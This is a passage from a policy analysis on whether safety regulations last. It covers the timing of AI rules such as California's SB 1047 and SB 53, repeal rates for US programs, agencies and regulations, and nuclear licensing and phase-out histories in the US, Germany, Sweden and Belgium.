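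Advocates of waiting also say that premature rules create opposition. Ball recalls that SB 1047 drew press from as far away as Germany and Japan, while SB 53 caused much less of a fight. But this comparison is weak evidence that the first bill did lasting damage. SB 53 requires less of companies, which could explain the milder reaction, and any opposition SB 1047 created did not stop California from passing SB 53 a year later. The first fight may even have made the second bill look moderate.

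A bigger problem with waiting is knowing when to stop. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of experts on European AI policy, one participant noted that the EU's AI Act took years to draft and that many people still called it rushed. Ball's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, argued that because AI keeps changing, the situation may never become clear, and that passing a rule a little early at least gives officials time to learn from it.

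#### What waiting can cost

The US government acted late in 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with powerful cybersecurity skills, in April. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) describes the government's response. In early June the White House set up a voluntary process for companies to share models before release. Less than two weeks later it banned worldwide access to Mythos and blocked the release of OpenAI's latest model, then lifted both restrictions at the end of the month. One senior adviser had called for an approval system like the one for drugs. The lack of a prepared process seems to have made the response harsher, which should worry people who oppose early rules because they fear heavy-handed ones.

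Leicht and Phillips-Robins think Mythos was a relatively easy case because software companies could use a private version to find and patch weaknesses in their software, perhaps within weeks. Vaccines and protective equipment take much longer. A government also can't recall an open-weight model after release, or chips after export. Waiting therefore makes more sense when people can repair the damage quickly.

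The industry also grows during the wait. In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Leicht puts the funding of political groups opposed to AI safety advocates at $200 million. But a bigger industry also attracts more public attention and concern, so delay helps supporters of regulation as well as opponents.

Winter and Bullock propose a middle course called radical optionality. Governments would avoid strict rules for now but spend heavily on the ability to regulate later, through reporting duties, outside audits, whistleblower protection and expert staff. They argue that this preparation takes years, so a government that starts only when the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late. They would also let an agency define which models a law covers. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train, but within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent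 less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind its leading system. An agency can update such a threshold without a new statute. A hostile administration could use the same power to narrow the law, though, so the flexibility might make the law less durable.

The choice between passing a rule now and waiting depends heavily on guesses, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a mediocre rule passed today has a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years and is worth 100 points if it does. A rule passed two years from now would be worth 150 points and have an 80 percent chance of lasting, but there is only a 50 percent chance that Congress could still pass it.

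| | Value if it lasts | Chance of passing | Chance of lasting | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass now | 100 | 100% | 60% | 60 |
| Wait two years | 150 | 50% | 80% | 60 |

Passing the rule now and waiting are equally good options. Serious harm during the two years would favor passing the rule now, while a backlash that made later laws harder to pass would favor waiting.

### Building support that outlasts the vote

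Advocates usually estimate a rule's chance of passing far more carefully than its chance of lasting. Patashnik and Weaver (2020) complain in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability* that analysts who consider politics at all tend to ask whether a policy can win enough votes, and rarely ask whether it will create a group of supporters after it passes.

Safety rules often spread their benefits thinly and impose large losses on a few groups. Eric Patashnik told the Niskanen Center in 2021 that policies like this are likely to run into trouble, and that public health rules struggle to build a broad coalition even when they do a lot of good. He also thinks organized interests predict a law's survival better than opinion polls taken when it passes.

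Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* followed major US reforms after enactment, and his later book *Countermobilization* (2023) studies their opponents. He argues that backlash needs three things: a motive, usually a loss that the policy imposes or threatens; the means to organize; and opportunities to fight, such as courts, state governments or sympathetic members of Congress. On this account, AI safety rules look vulnerable because their costs fall on a few rich companies, which can contest a rule in many places in the American system.

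For *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State* (2022), Patashnik coded 1,932 New York Times articles from 1960 to 2019 that covered domestic policy and used the word "backlash". The most articles appeared in 1964 (171) and 1966 (131), followed by 2017, 2016 and 2019. In the 1960s the articles were mostly about civil rights, but by the 2010s they covered health care, trade, immigration and many other issues. Where a backlash had a clear political direction, it was usually conservative. Patashnik blames backlash on party polarization, cultural change and the growth of government, which gives people more policies to resist.

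The book then examines cases in detail, including health care, gun control and trade. SoRelle (2025), in a review of *Countermobilization*, notes that it also covers policies that provoked no backlash, such as the savings and loan bailout. The cases without backlash are valuable because studying backlashes alone could not show what causes them.

The newspaper data have serious limits, though, as evidence of how long safety rules last. They count articles, so one long controversy can look like many. They depend on journalists using a particular word, and they miss lobbying that nobody reports. Most importantly, they measure resistance but not its results. Patashnik himself says that backlashes do not always lead to reversals and that dismantling programs remains difficult.

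SoRelle objects instead that Patashnik's definition of backlash is too broad. It covers patients annoyed by their health insurance and interest groups protecting their budgets, which she suspects is ordinary politics. She suggests reserving "backlash" for groups that fear a loss of status. Under her definition, a company lobbying against an expensive testing rule would not be part of a backlash. The broader definition is more useful for studying whether safety rules last, because ordinary lobbying can end a rule too.

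The advice to build support first is also hard to follow, because policy feedback starts only once a law is in force. Auditors, for example, cannot defend their contracts before a law requires audits, so waiting for a strong coalition could mean waiting forever. Leicht suggests using an existing coalition, by tying frontier safety to issues that voters already care about. A child safety law could require tests for deceptive or flattering behavior in AI models, which would also be useful for more advanced systems.

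If a rule's most capable defenders are the large firms it regulates, as in Yandle's theory, their support will also make it easier to believe the charge that the rule protects incumbents.

### Where the views part

These positions, along with the view that governments should undo safety rules, depend on different answers to four questions:

1. How often do governments undo rules at all? If nearly all rules survive, passing a mediocre one today is a good bet. If many are repealed or wither within a few years, speed is worth much less.
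2. Who drives reversal? If voters do, advocates need rules whose benefits people can see. If industry money does, they need organized defenders, and delay may give their opponents time to grow richer.
3. Does the incumbent-protection charge raise the risk? It could turn the public and small firms against a rule. But Yandle's theory implies the opposite for rules that really do protect incumbents, and the charge may also be something opponents say about every rule, with no effect on its fate.
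4. Does design lower the risk? Patashnik looks for rules that create committed supporters, while Winter and Bullock want rules that officials can update. If neither makes much difference, a rule's survival depends mainly on who wins the next election.

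## How often laws and programs of any kind are undone

When a new government repeals a safety law after three years, backlash may not be the cause, because governments also drop laws that nobody campaigned against. A count of repeals therefore means little without a base rate, which is how often laws and programs end in ordinary politics. Nobody has measured this rate for safety rules as a group, but researchers have measured it for federal programs, state referendums, government agencies and federal regulations. Their estimates range from a small fraction of one percent to more than half, mostly because they counted different things over different periods.

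### Federal programs

Federal programs end more often than many academics used to assume, according to a 2010 study by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell of all 2,059 programs that began between 1971 and 2003. In UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*, Howell rejected the old assumption that a program was close to immortal once enacted.

The three political scientists separated death, when a program ended outright, from mutation, when it continued in an altered form. In each of its first ten years, a program had about a 1 percent chance of dying and a 4 to 5 percent chance of either dying or mutating. Congress was therefore three or four times as likely to alter a program as to end it.

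Small yearly risks compound. If a program has a 1 percent chance of being ended each year, its chance of lasting 20 years is 0.99 to the 20th power, or about 82 percent. The table does the same calculation for the other rates.

| Yearly risk | Left after 4 years | Left after 10 years | Left after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (death only) | 96% | 90% | 82% |
| 4% (death or mutation, low end) | 85% | 66% | 44% |
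| 4.5% (death or mutation, midpoint) | 83% | 63% | 40% |
| 5% (death or mutation, high end) | 81% | 60% | 36% |

The 20-year column is too pessimistic, because the risks to a program fall steadily once it has survived about a decade. If both risks halved after the tenth year, for example, 86 percent of programs would still exist after 20 years and about 50 percent would be unaltered.

UChicago News attributes the falling risk partly to the interest groups and officials who gather around a program and protect it. This effect, called policy feedback, is plausible for programs that hand out money. But the risk would also fall without any defenders if some programs were weak from the start and others sturdy, because the weak ones would end early and those left after ten years would be mostly sturdy. Advocates who hope a rule will become safe once it survives its first decade are relying on policy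 feedback.

Programs also ended or changed more often when control of Congress switched parties, and the risk grew with the ideological distance between the new Congress and the one that had created the program. Terminations jumped in the first year of the Reagan administration, when Republicans had just gained 35 House seats and control of the Senate, and cuts jumped again with the new conservative majority of the 1990s.

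So the yearly averages don't show how much the risk is concentrated in certain years. A program may face almost no risk of being undone for six years and then a great deal in the seventh. Laws passed shortly before their supporters lose power are most at risk, because Congress turns hostile while they are still new.

### Close referendums

A law's survival does not show that passing it made a difference, because the same law might have passed a few years later anyway. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied this using more than 800 state policies that US voters narrowly approved or rejected after 1900. The abstract, posted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (*Persistence in policy*, 2023), describes the study as the first systematic evidence on how persistent policy choices are.

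Popular policies pass easily and probably last longer too, so counting how many approved policies are still in force would not show how much passing a policy affects whether it is in force later. Freitas-Groff therefore used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a cutoff, and included only votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. A policy that won 51 percent of the vote and one that won 49 percent probably had about the same public support, and rain on election day might have changed either result. If the winners are in force far more often decades later, the most likely reason is that they passed.

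Freitas-Groff estimates that passing a policy raised the chance of it operating 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80 percent of policies that had narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of those that had narrowly failed. Many of the latter had passed on a later attempt, usually within the first few decades. The 100-year figure comes from votes held before the mid-1920s, so the 20- and 40-year estimates are a better guide to modern politics.

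These results are compatible with the high rates of death and mutation among federal programs because the two methods measure different things. Suppose 100 policies barely passed and 100 barely failed, and that, with the results rounded, 80 of the first group and 40 of the second are in force a century later. Berry, Burden and Howell's method would count the 20 passed policies that disappeared, while Freitas-Groff's measures the gap between 80 and 40. If all the failed policies had eventually become law too, the effect of passing would have been close to zero even if every passed policy had survived.

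The two studies differ on how fast policies disappear. Keeping 80 percent after a century means losing about 0.2 percent a year, a fifth of the rate at which young federal programs end. One likely reason is that Congress has to keep funding a program, while a state law stays in force until somebody repeals it. A state law can also be harder to repeal. In California, for example, the legislature generally needs voters' approval to repeal a law they passed by initiative.

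Freitas-Groff and the program researchers also disagree about why policies last, which matters more for safety rules than the numbers do. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that policies build their own support over time or that voters come to favor them. The explanation that best fits the referendum data is that a question reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high, then interest falls back to normal and nobody bothers to reopen it. Policies that directly affected more people, or had more news coverage before the campaign, were somewhat less likely to last.

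Inattention does little to protect a rule that costs a rich industry money every year, because the industry won't forget about it. Passage may also matter less for frontier AI rules. Freitas-Groff found hints that it matters less for policies that politicians can easily adjust, such as taxes, because a failed proposal often returns in a weaker form. California's SB 1047 failed and returned in a weaker form as SB 53 within a year.

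### Agencies

A safety rule usually needs an agency to enforce it. David Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, followed 426 US agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 of them, or 59 percent, had ended by 1997 (the article prints 62 percent).

Earlier research had suggested that agencies almost never disappear. Herbert Kaufman reported in 1976 that only 27 of 421 had disappeared. But he had started from agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973, so his sample missed any that began and ended between those dates. A count of safety rules can have the same flaw, because rules that lasted 50 years are much easier to find than rules that lasted two.

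Lewis defined termination broadly. He counted agencies that lost their name, location and some of their functions, even if much of their work continued elsewhere, but not those that only changed their name or moved whole into a larger body. When Congress closed the Interstate Commerce Commission, it created the Surface Transportation Board to take over the remaining functions. Congress closed the Bureau of Mines in the mid-1990s, and most of its functions ended. The National Biological Service also closed, but most of its staff and work moved to the US Geological Survey.

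Across the 6,550 agency-years in Lewis's data, an average of 3.8 of every 100 agencies were terminated each year. This is close to the rate at which young federal programs died or mutated, and well above the rate for deaths alone, which makes sense because Lewis's terminations include many reorganizations. Roughly 4 percent a year may be a fair estimate of how often the federal government ends or substantially changes an agency or program, though the two studies overlap in period and cover only the United States.

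Politics drove much of the turnover. An agency's yearly risk of being terminated was about two-thirds higher when the president was from a different party than the one in office at the agency's creation. The risk was roughly twice as high when one party held both Congress and the White House as when control was divided. It more than tripled when full control passed from one party to the other. Agencies in that position were about 20 percent less likely to last ten years.

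Agencies that Congress created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. Some of that difference may come from Congress writing statutes for agencies that already had broad support. But some surely arises because a president can close an agency that a predecessor created by order but cannot simply close one created by statute.

### Federal rules that Congress canceled

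For federal regulations there is an almost complete count of one kind of reversal, cancellation under the Congressional Review Act.

| Period | Rules canceled | President who signed |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1 | George W. Bush |
| 2017–2018 | 16 | Donald Trump |
| 2021 | 3 | Joe Biden |
| 2025 | 22 | Donald Trump |
| January–October 2026 | 1 | Donald Trump |

The first cancellation removed a workplace safety standard on repetitive strain and similar injuries, which the Clinton administration had issued in its last months. Most later cancellations removed other kinds of rules. Of the 22 in 2025, 18 concerned the environment, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026). The rest included a tax-reporting rule for cryptocurrency brokers. The Senate also voted to cancel fuel-system standards for hydrogen vehicles, written to prevent deaths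 from fires and explosions, but the American Action Forum's tracker recorded no House vote.

Every wave of repeals under the Congressional Review Act came soon after the White House changed hands and the new president's party also controlled Congress. Without that combination, the Act repeals almost no rules. Biden, for example, vetoed 11 resolutions in 2023 and 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act*.

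Congress canceled 36 of the more than 91,000 rules that agencies sent it between 1996 and June 2025, or 0.04 percent, according to Pacific Legal Foundation's *The Congressional Review Act*. But most of those rules were routine, and nobody wanted to cancel them. Members of Congress introduced only 506 resolutions to cancel rules in that time, and 7 percent of them became law. The share of targeted rules that Congress canceled must be higher than 7 percent, because the House and the Senate often introduce separate resolutions against the same rule. The cancellation rate among targeted rules was therefore at least 175 times the rate among all rules.

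#### Late rules and old ones

A rule's timing affects its chances of survival. Only 13 of the 22 cancellations in 2025 involved rules that agencies had submitted in the usual way during an administration's last months, when rules are vulnerable. For the Biden administration, that period began on August 16, 2024. In five of the 13 cases, an advocacy group had won a court order forcing the agency to finish the rule by a late deadline. Those five rules were cancelled within months, and the agencies were barred from issuing anything substantially the same.

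The Biden administration had rushed to finish its most important rules, including greenhouse gas limits for vehicles and power plants, earlier in 2024, so Congress could not use the Act against them. The White House office that reviews regulations also cleared more than 100 major rules, not counting those under court-ordered deadlines, during the months when Congress could still use the Act, and Congress canceled only two. Richard Revesz, who ran the office at the time and wrote the analysis in The Regulatory Review, credits its screening for the low number. He has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the rate is low whoever deserves the credit. Finishing a rule early protected it only from Congress, and the new administration could still repeal it through the agency.

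Some old rules are no longer safe from the Act. The 60-day period for challenging a rule starts when Congress receives it, but agencies rarely submit documents that they don't regard as rules, such as guidance and land plans, so the period for these never starts and can't expire. In 2025 Republicans asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, whether six federal land plans counted as rules. The office decided that they did, the period opened, and Congress canceled all six, including one from 2022.

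In April 2026 Congress canceled a ban on mining in part of a Minnesota national forest, more than three years after the Interior Department issued it. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Continued Evolution of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) advises agencies to protect themselves by sending guidance and similar documents to Congress at the time of issue. That advice would matter for AI policy, much of which has taken the form of guidance.

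The count may still rise before the new Congress begins. On December 2, 2026, a resolution against federal approval of a California rule on pollution from docked ships was listed for the Senate floor, according to Newsroom America. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, and the Act "may take on a different role", according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Implications of the Midterms for the Congressional Review Act* (2026). They are unlikely to cancel many rules with it at first, because President Trump can veto any resolution against his own agencies' rules. If the past pattern holds, the next wave of cancellations will come in 2029 at the earliest, and only if Democrats win the White House and control Congress that year.

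### Repeals that failed in court

Agencies can also repeal their own rules, and no comparable count exists of how often they do. There is good evidence, however, on how repeals fared in court during the first Trump administration. An early tally in Brookings' *Trump's deregulatory efforts keep losing in court* found that the administration had won one case and lost or abandoned 18. By December 2020 it had won 28 of 165 cases, or 17 percent (Taylor 2020, *Has the Trump administration lost more than 80% of legal challenges*).

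Agencies normally win far more often than they did under the Trump administration, averaging 69 percent of cases across the eleven studies that Brookings cites. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the tallies for the Trump administration count a policy that an agency withdrew after being sued as a loss. Bloomberg Law also counted withdrawals as losses, across a wider set of agency actions, and found a win rate of 23 percent. Still, the difference in counting is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

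Many of the plaintiffs argued that agencies had skipped required steps. An agency can fix that by starting again, but this takes time. The biggest rollbacks came only in 2020, and Trump then lost the election, so nobody in the administration was left to defend them in court (E&E News, *What Trump's dismal deregulatory record means for Biden*). Sometimes a rule's supporters did not need to win the argument, as long as the case outlasted the president's term.

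Supporters of safety rules can now rely less on courts to limit rollbacks. *In First Year, Trump Lost Most Cases But Often Won Appeals* (Bayles, 2026), a review of more than 400 lawsuits, found that the administration lost nearly twice as often as it won in the first year of Trump's second term, but did better on appeal. The lawsuits covered every kind of policy, so the results are not a success rate for deregulation. Inside Climate News' *Trump 2.0 Environmental Case Scorecard* says courts largely reined in the first term's environmental rollbacks but are less certain to do so again. Trump appointees now hold 28 percent of federal judgeships.

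Courts can also undo rules as well as protect them. If agencies win 69 percent of ordinary cases, they lose about three in ten, including some in which an industry has challenged a new rule.

### Using these rates for safety rules

Federal programs probably have more eager defenders than safety rules do. The recipients of a program that pays farmers or funds clinics will notice within a month if the money stops, whereas a safety rule's benefits are usually spread thinly over many people. For this reason alone, safety rules would likely be undone more often than programs. But a rule costs the government little to keep, so it can last through a budget crisis that would end a program.

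The referendum results probably overstate how durable safety rules are, because they come mostly from policies that people stopped fighting about. None of the studies measures quiet non-enforcement well. Mutation doesn't always weaken a program, since Congress sometimes changes one to expand it.

The larger problem is that all these rates include policies nobody attacked. The incumbent-protection charge comes up only when a rule already has opponents, so rules that face it should be undone more often than average even if the charge persuades nobody. A fair test would compare them with rules that opponents attacked on other grounds, such as cost.

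Without that comparison, the program data give a rough minimum. At the rates for young federal programs, about 5 percent would die within five years and about 21 percent would die or mutate. If governments reversed or weakened one in five attacked safety rules over five years, those rules would be lasting about as well as ordinary federal programs that face no particular opposition. A rate of about one in two would be hard to explain by normal turnover.

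## Nuclear power: licensing rules and phase-out laws

Governments have tried to limit the dangers of nuclear power in two ways. Licensing rules let a company build and run a reactor if it meets conditions on design, security and radiation. Phase-out laws ban new reactors, close existing ones by a deadline, or do both. Companies that want to build reactors object to licensing rules, while phase-out laws mostly hurt the utilities that already own reactors. The charge that safety rules protect incumbents therefore fits licensing rules much better than phase-out laws.

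### Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to both promote a civilian nuclear industry and regulate its safety. During the 1960s, a growing number of critics argued that the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too weak, according to a history by its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They saw a conflict of interest, since strict rules would have slowed the industry the AEC was supposed to promote.

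By 1974 even supporters of nuclear power agreed that one agency should not both promote and regulate it. On October 11, President Ford signed the law that abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, as the official history of the breakup recounts (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). In January 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation, and another new agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over research and development.

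Critics of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) said the industry had captured it. They thought it was too lenient and wanted a more independent regulator. The safety rules stayed in force after the AEC was abolished, because the law moved all its licensing functions to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A count of terminated agencies like Lewis's could record the AEC as a loss, even though companies needed a license to build a reactor both before and after the change.

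### The complaint from small-reactor developers

Fifty years later, the main complaint about the NRC was that it was too strict. In a lawsuit filed at the end of 2024, Texas, Utah and the start-up Last Energy challenged a rule that the AEC had adopted in 1956. World Nuclear News' *Lawsuit challenges NRC on SMR regulation* (2025) explains that the rule requires federal construction and operating licenses for every reactor, however small or low-risk. The plaintiffs argued that Congress had never given the NRC authority over the smallest and safest designs. Deseret News' *nuclear energy at center of lawsuit* (2025) quotes their complaint, which accused the agency of regulating new construction so as to "ensure that it almost never happens", and reports that Louisiana had joined the suit.

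A fixed licensing cost is a heavier burden on small reactors than on large ones. Suppose a license review costs $50 million whatever the design. That is $50 per kilowatt of capacity for a 1,000-megawatt reactor, but $2,500 per kilowatt for a 20-megawatt one, which could ruin the project. If the small developer can get its design approved once and then build 50 copies, the cost falls to $50 per kilowatt. Small firms therefore most need a way to avoid repeating the review for every unit.

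Last Energy said the NRC had forced it to look abroad. By 2024 it had agreements to develop more than 50 reactors in Europe, according to the complaint quoted in KSL's *Louisiana joins Utah, Texas in suit on nuclear reactors*. Since an agreement may not lead to a reactor, this is better evidence of where the company was looking for customers than of how many plants the rule had prevented.

The AEC can hardly have written the rule to protect incumbents, since the United States had no commercial nuclear industry in 1956. *NRC lawsuit could hand states power over advanced reactors* (Camacho, 2025) reports that many people in today's industry feared a victory for the plaintiffs. They had a reason to worry besides new competition. If the NRC lost its authority over small reactors, the states would probably take over, and a company selling one design across the country might have to satisfy many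 regulators.

The parties settled on December 1, 2026, without a court deciding who was right, and the 1956 rule stayed in place. The plaintiffs gave up their claims about how the NRC had interpreted its authority in certain proceedings. secwatch.observer's *Deep Fission, Last Energy, Valar settle NRC lawsuit* (2026), a summary of a filing by one of two other reactor companies in the case, says that the NRC promised to work with that company in good faith on a path to a license. Nobody can enforce the promise in court, and the NRC did not concede that the claims had merit.

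By then Last Energy had turned to the Department of Energy, which can authorize test reactors itself. In October the department approved the safety analysis for the company's pilot reactor in Texas. Only a readiness review remained before the department could allow the reactor to operate, according to World Nuclear News' *Last Energy's Texas micro-modular reactor clears safety analysis* (2026). A developer still needs NRC approval to sell reactors commercially, but it can now have a working reactor when it applies.

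### The ADVANCE Act and the 2025 order

Congress had already responded to complaints about slow licensing with the ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024. The Act cut the hourly fees that developers of advanced reactors pay for reviews, and required the NRC to regulate efficiently and in a way that "does not unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. It left the licensing system in place. Republicans and Democrats both voted for it in large numbers, and the Senate passed it by 88 votes to 2, so a change of government does not explain it.

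President Trump went much further on May 23, 2025, with the executive order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. According to the order, companies completed 133 of the reactors that the government authorized between 1954 and 1978, but only two authorized since then have entered commercial operation. Trump criticized the NRC for trying to protect Americans from the most remote risks without regard for the drawbacks, and for billing applicants by the hour, which rewards slow reviews.

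The order told the NRC to:

- decide on any new reactor within 18 months, and on the continued operation of an existing one within a year
- reconsider its radiation standards
- cut staff, though not necessarily in new reactor licensing
- reduce its independent safety advisory committee to the minimum the law requires
- propose a "wholesale revision" of its regulations within 9 months and finish it within 18, or by November 23, 2026

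One of the order's stated goals is to lower "regulatory and cost barriers to entry" for new reactor technologies. This is close to the charge that safety rules protect incumbents, but the order attributes the barriers to an overcautious agency, not to established companies using the rules against their rivals, and it includes easier terms for existing plants too. Developers also blame the agency. Isaiah Taylor, founder of the reactor company Valar Atomics, told NPR that the safety rules were "largely reactionary to Three Mile Island", the Pennsylvania plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979 (Michigan Public, 2025).

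The order also requires the NRC's mission to include "facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety". This partly restores the combination of promoting and regulating nuclear power that Congress ended in 1974, though the Department of Energy still runs the programs that fund and develop reactors. The ADVANCE Act had already begun this shift, with much wider support than the order had. The NRC changed its mission statement in January 2025, four months before the order, to mention enabling nuclear technology.

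### A new majority at the commission

Five commissioners lead the NRC. They serve five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. In early June 2025 three were Democrats. On June 13 Trump fired one of them, Christopher Hanson, whose term ran until 2029. Annie Caputo, a Republican, left at the end of July, almost a year early. The Senate confirmed the Republican David Wright to another term, and in December two more Republicans, Ho Nieh and Doug Weaver, joined. Trump made Nieh chairman in January 2026. Republicans then held a three-to-two majority, which they would not have had if Hanson had served out his term.

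The law allows a president to remove an NRC commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In June 2026 the Supreme Court gave Trump more power over independent agencies, and critics said he could use the ruling against the NRC (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026, *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*).

The NRC's independence is now in dispute. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, said in September that Trump's orders had "compromised the political independence and oversight authority" of the agency, partly because it must submit rule changes to the White House. Nieh rejected this in an interview with Reuters, saying that the NRC still makes and owns its decisions. Murphy (2026) reports both views in *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*. Nieh knows the agency from the inside but owes his post to Trump. He also described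 the NRC as following general policies set by the administration, like any executive agency, which is hard to reconcile with the independence that Congress intended in 1974.

### What the NRC had rewritten by December 2026

The NRC missed the order's deadline for finishing the revision. In May 2026 it reported that it had finalized 5 of 27 planned rules (NRC, 2026). Those it described mostly concerned procedure, such as how it handles document requests. It finalized its first major change to reactor regulations only in October, 17 months after the order. The table shows the status of the most important rules in early December. The expected dates come from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), last updated in September.

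| Subject | Status |
|---|---|
| Assessing whether a new reactor could withstand an aircraft crash | Final since April 2026; the requirement now has a conditional expiry date |
| Using test data from Energy Department and military reactors | Final, October 2026 |
| Hearings on contested licenses | Final, October 2026 |
| Reviews by the safety advisory committee | Issued November 2026; comments open until December 17 |
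| Security at nuclear plants | Proposed; final version expected January 2027 |
| Licensing of microreactors | Proposed; final version expected January 2027 |
| Radiation protection | Proposed; final version expected February 2027 |
| Reactor licensing, safety oversight and siting | Proposed; final version expected February 2027 |

The NRC's final rule on test data is milder than Trump's order. The order told the NRC to consider only new risks when the Energy Department or the military had already tested a design. The NRC received 136 comments on its proposal, and the final version makes clear that applicants must still meet every requirement and explain how the commercial reactor differs from the tested one. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives the agency's account.

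The hearings rule also leaves safety standards unchanged, but it could weaken the scrutiny behind them. Hearings used to start after NRC staff finished their technical review. They will now start as soon as the agency accepts an objection for argument, and most should end in about a year, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Objectors may therefore have to make much of their case before seeing the staff's conclusions.

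The advisory committee's experts will concentrate on new designs and important safety questions. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) quotes its chairman in support of the change. In the investor newsletter *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, Gayed (2026) counts 85 license renewals that would no longer need the committee's review. The NRC could not abolish the committee, because Congress created it by statute.

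Some proposed safety rules were blocked before enactment. In February 2026 the NRC dropped three proposals on the security of spent fuel and other radioactive material, one of them pending since 2007. It cited the order among its reasons, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel*.

The largest decisions are still to come. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal that may be the most consequential change to reactor licensing in a generation. The NRC's radiation proposal has drawn more political attention. The NRC bases its radiation limits on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that harm is proportional to dose down to zero. If a dose of 1,000 millisieverts raises a person's risk of fatal cancer by about 5 percentage points, the model predicts that 1 millisievert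 raises it by 0.005 points. No study of a realistic size could detect an effect that small, so the data can neither confirm nor rule out the prediction. In 2021 the NRC refused petitions to abandon the model. Senator Patty Murray, a Democrat, asked for more time to comment on the new radiation proposal, and Nieh (2026) replied that 45 days was enough.

On the outcome scale, the requirement to license every reactor counts as kept, and the aircraft requirement counts as weakened. The radiation limits count as kept for now. December 2026 is about three months too early to judge the whole system.

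### Phase-outs in Germany, Sweden and Belgium

#### Germany

Germany's first phase-out law took effect in April 2002, 16 years after the Chernobyl disaster. No recent accident had prompted it, but the Greens had entered the federal government for the first time in 1998, in a coalition with the Social Democrats. The coalition negotiated the terms with the utilities. The law banned new plants and set a limit on how much electricity each existing reactor could produce before it closed, based on a working life of about 32 years.

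Germany's Christian Democrats and Free Democrats won the 2009 election. In December 2010 they gave older reactors 8 more years and newer ones 14, but kept the ban on new plants. Three months later a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Within days the coalition, led by Chancellor Angela Merkel, ordered the oldest reactors to shut. That summer it passed a law that closed eight reactors for good and set closing dates for the other nine, the last in December 2022.

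After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and gas became scarce, a government of Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats kept Germany's last three reactors running for an extra three and a half months, until April 15, 2023.

#### Sweden

Sweden held a referendum in March 1980, a year after the Three Mile Island accident. All three options on the ballot involved an eventual phase-out of nuclear power. Parliament, under a center-right coalition, then decided to finish the country's 12 planned reactors and close them all by 2010. In 1987, after Chernobyl, a Social Democratic government added a legal ban on permits for new reactors.

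In 1997 Sweden's Social Democrats and two other parties dropped the phase-out deadline, in a deal that closed the two reactors at Barsebäck. A center-right government elected in 2006 won a vote in 2010, by 174 to 172, to let companies replace old reactors at existing sites, up to a total of ten. Another right-wing government came to power in 2022, when electricity prices were high, and removed the limits on the number and location of reactors from January 2024. Six of the 12 reactors had closed by then, but the owners had shut four of them largely because they were losing money.

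#### Belgium

Belgium passed its phase-out law in January 2003, under a coalition of liberals, socialists and greens. The law banned new nuclear plants and required each existing reactor to close after 40 years, between 2015 and 2025. Later governments made exceptions for three reactors. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, a coalition that included the greens agreed to keep two more running until 2035.

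A new Belgian government took office in February 2025 without the Greens. In May, parliament voted 102 to 8, with 31 abstentions, to repeal both the ban on new reactors and the closing dates for existing ones. Three of the country's seven reactors had already closed, and two more closed before the end of the year. Their owner had spent years planning for closure, and the repeal could not by itself restore the plants or their staff.

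#### How long each policy lasted

| Policy | In force | Duration | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, first phase-out timetable | April 2002 to December 2010 | 8.6 years | Weakened |
| Germany, longer reactor lives | December 2010 to August 2011 | 8 months | Replaced by a faster phase-out |
| Germany, second phase-out | August 2011 to April 2023 | 11.7 years | Completed |
| Sweden, phase-out | June 1980 to January 2011 | 30.5 years | Replaced by a milder limit |
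| Sweden, limit of ten reactors | January 2011 to January 2024 | 13 years | Repealed |
| Belgium, phase-out | January 2003 to May 2025 | 22.3 years | Repealed |

These durations overstate how long the Swedish and Belgian policies held. Sweden gave up its deadline after 17 years, and Belgium made its first exception after about 11. Still, first retreats after 9, 11 and 17 years are not unusual compared with US federal programs, and three countries are too few to be strong evidence either way.

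### What explains the turns

Leaving aside smaller exceptions, these countries changed direction eight times. Sweden's decision in 1980 and Germany's in 2011 followed accidents. The other six changes came after a new coalition took power, usually within four years. Energy prices probably contributed to the changes in Sweden in 2023 and Belgium in 2025, but where the governing parties stayed the same, the 2022 price crisis only delayed the closure of existing reactors.

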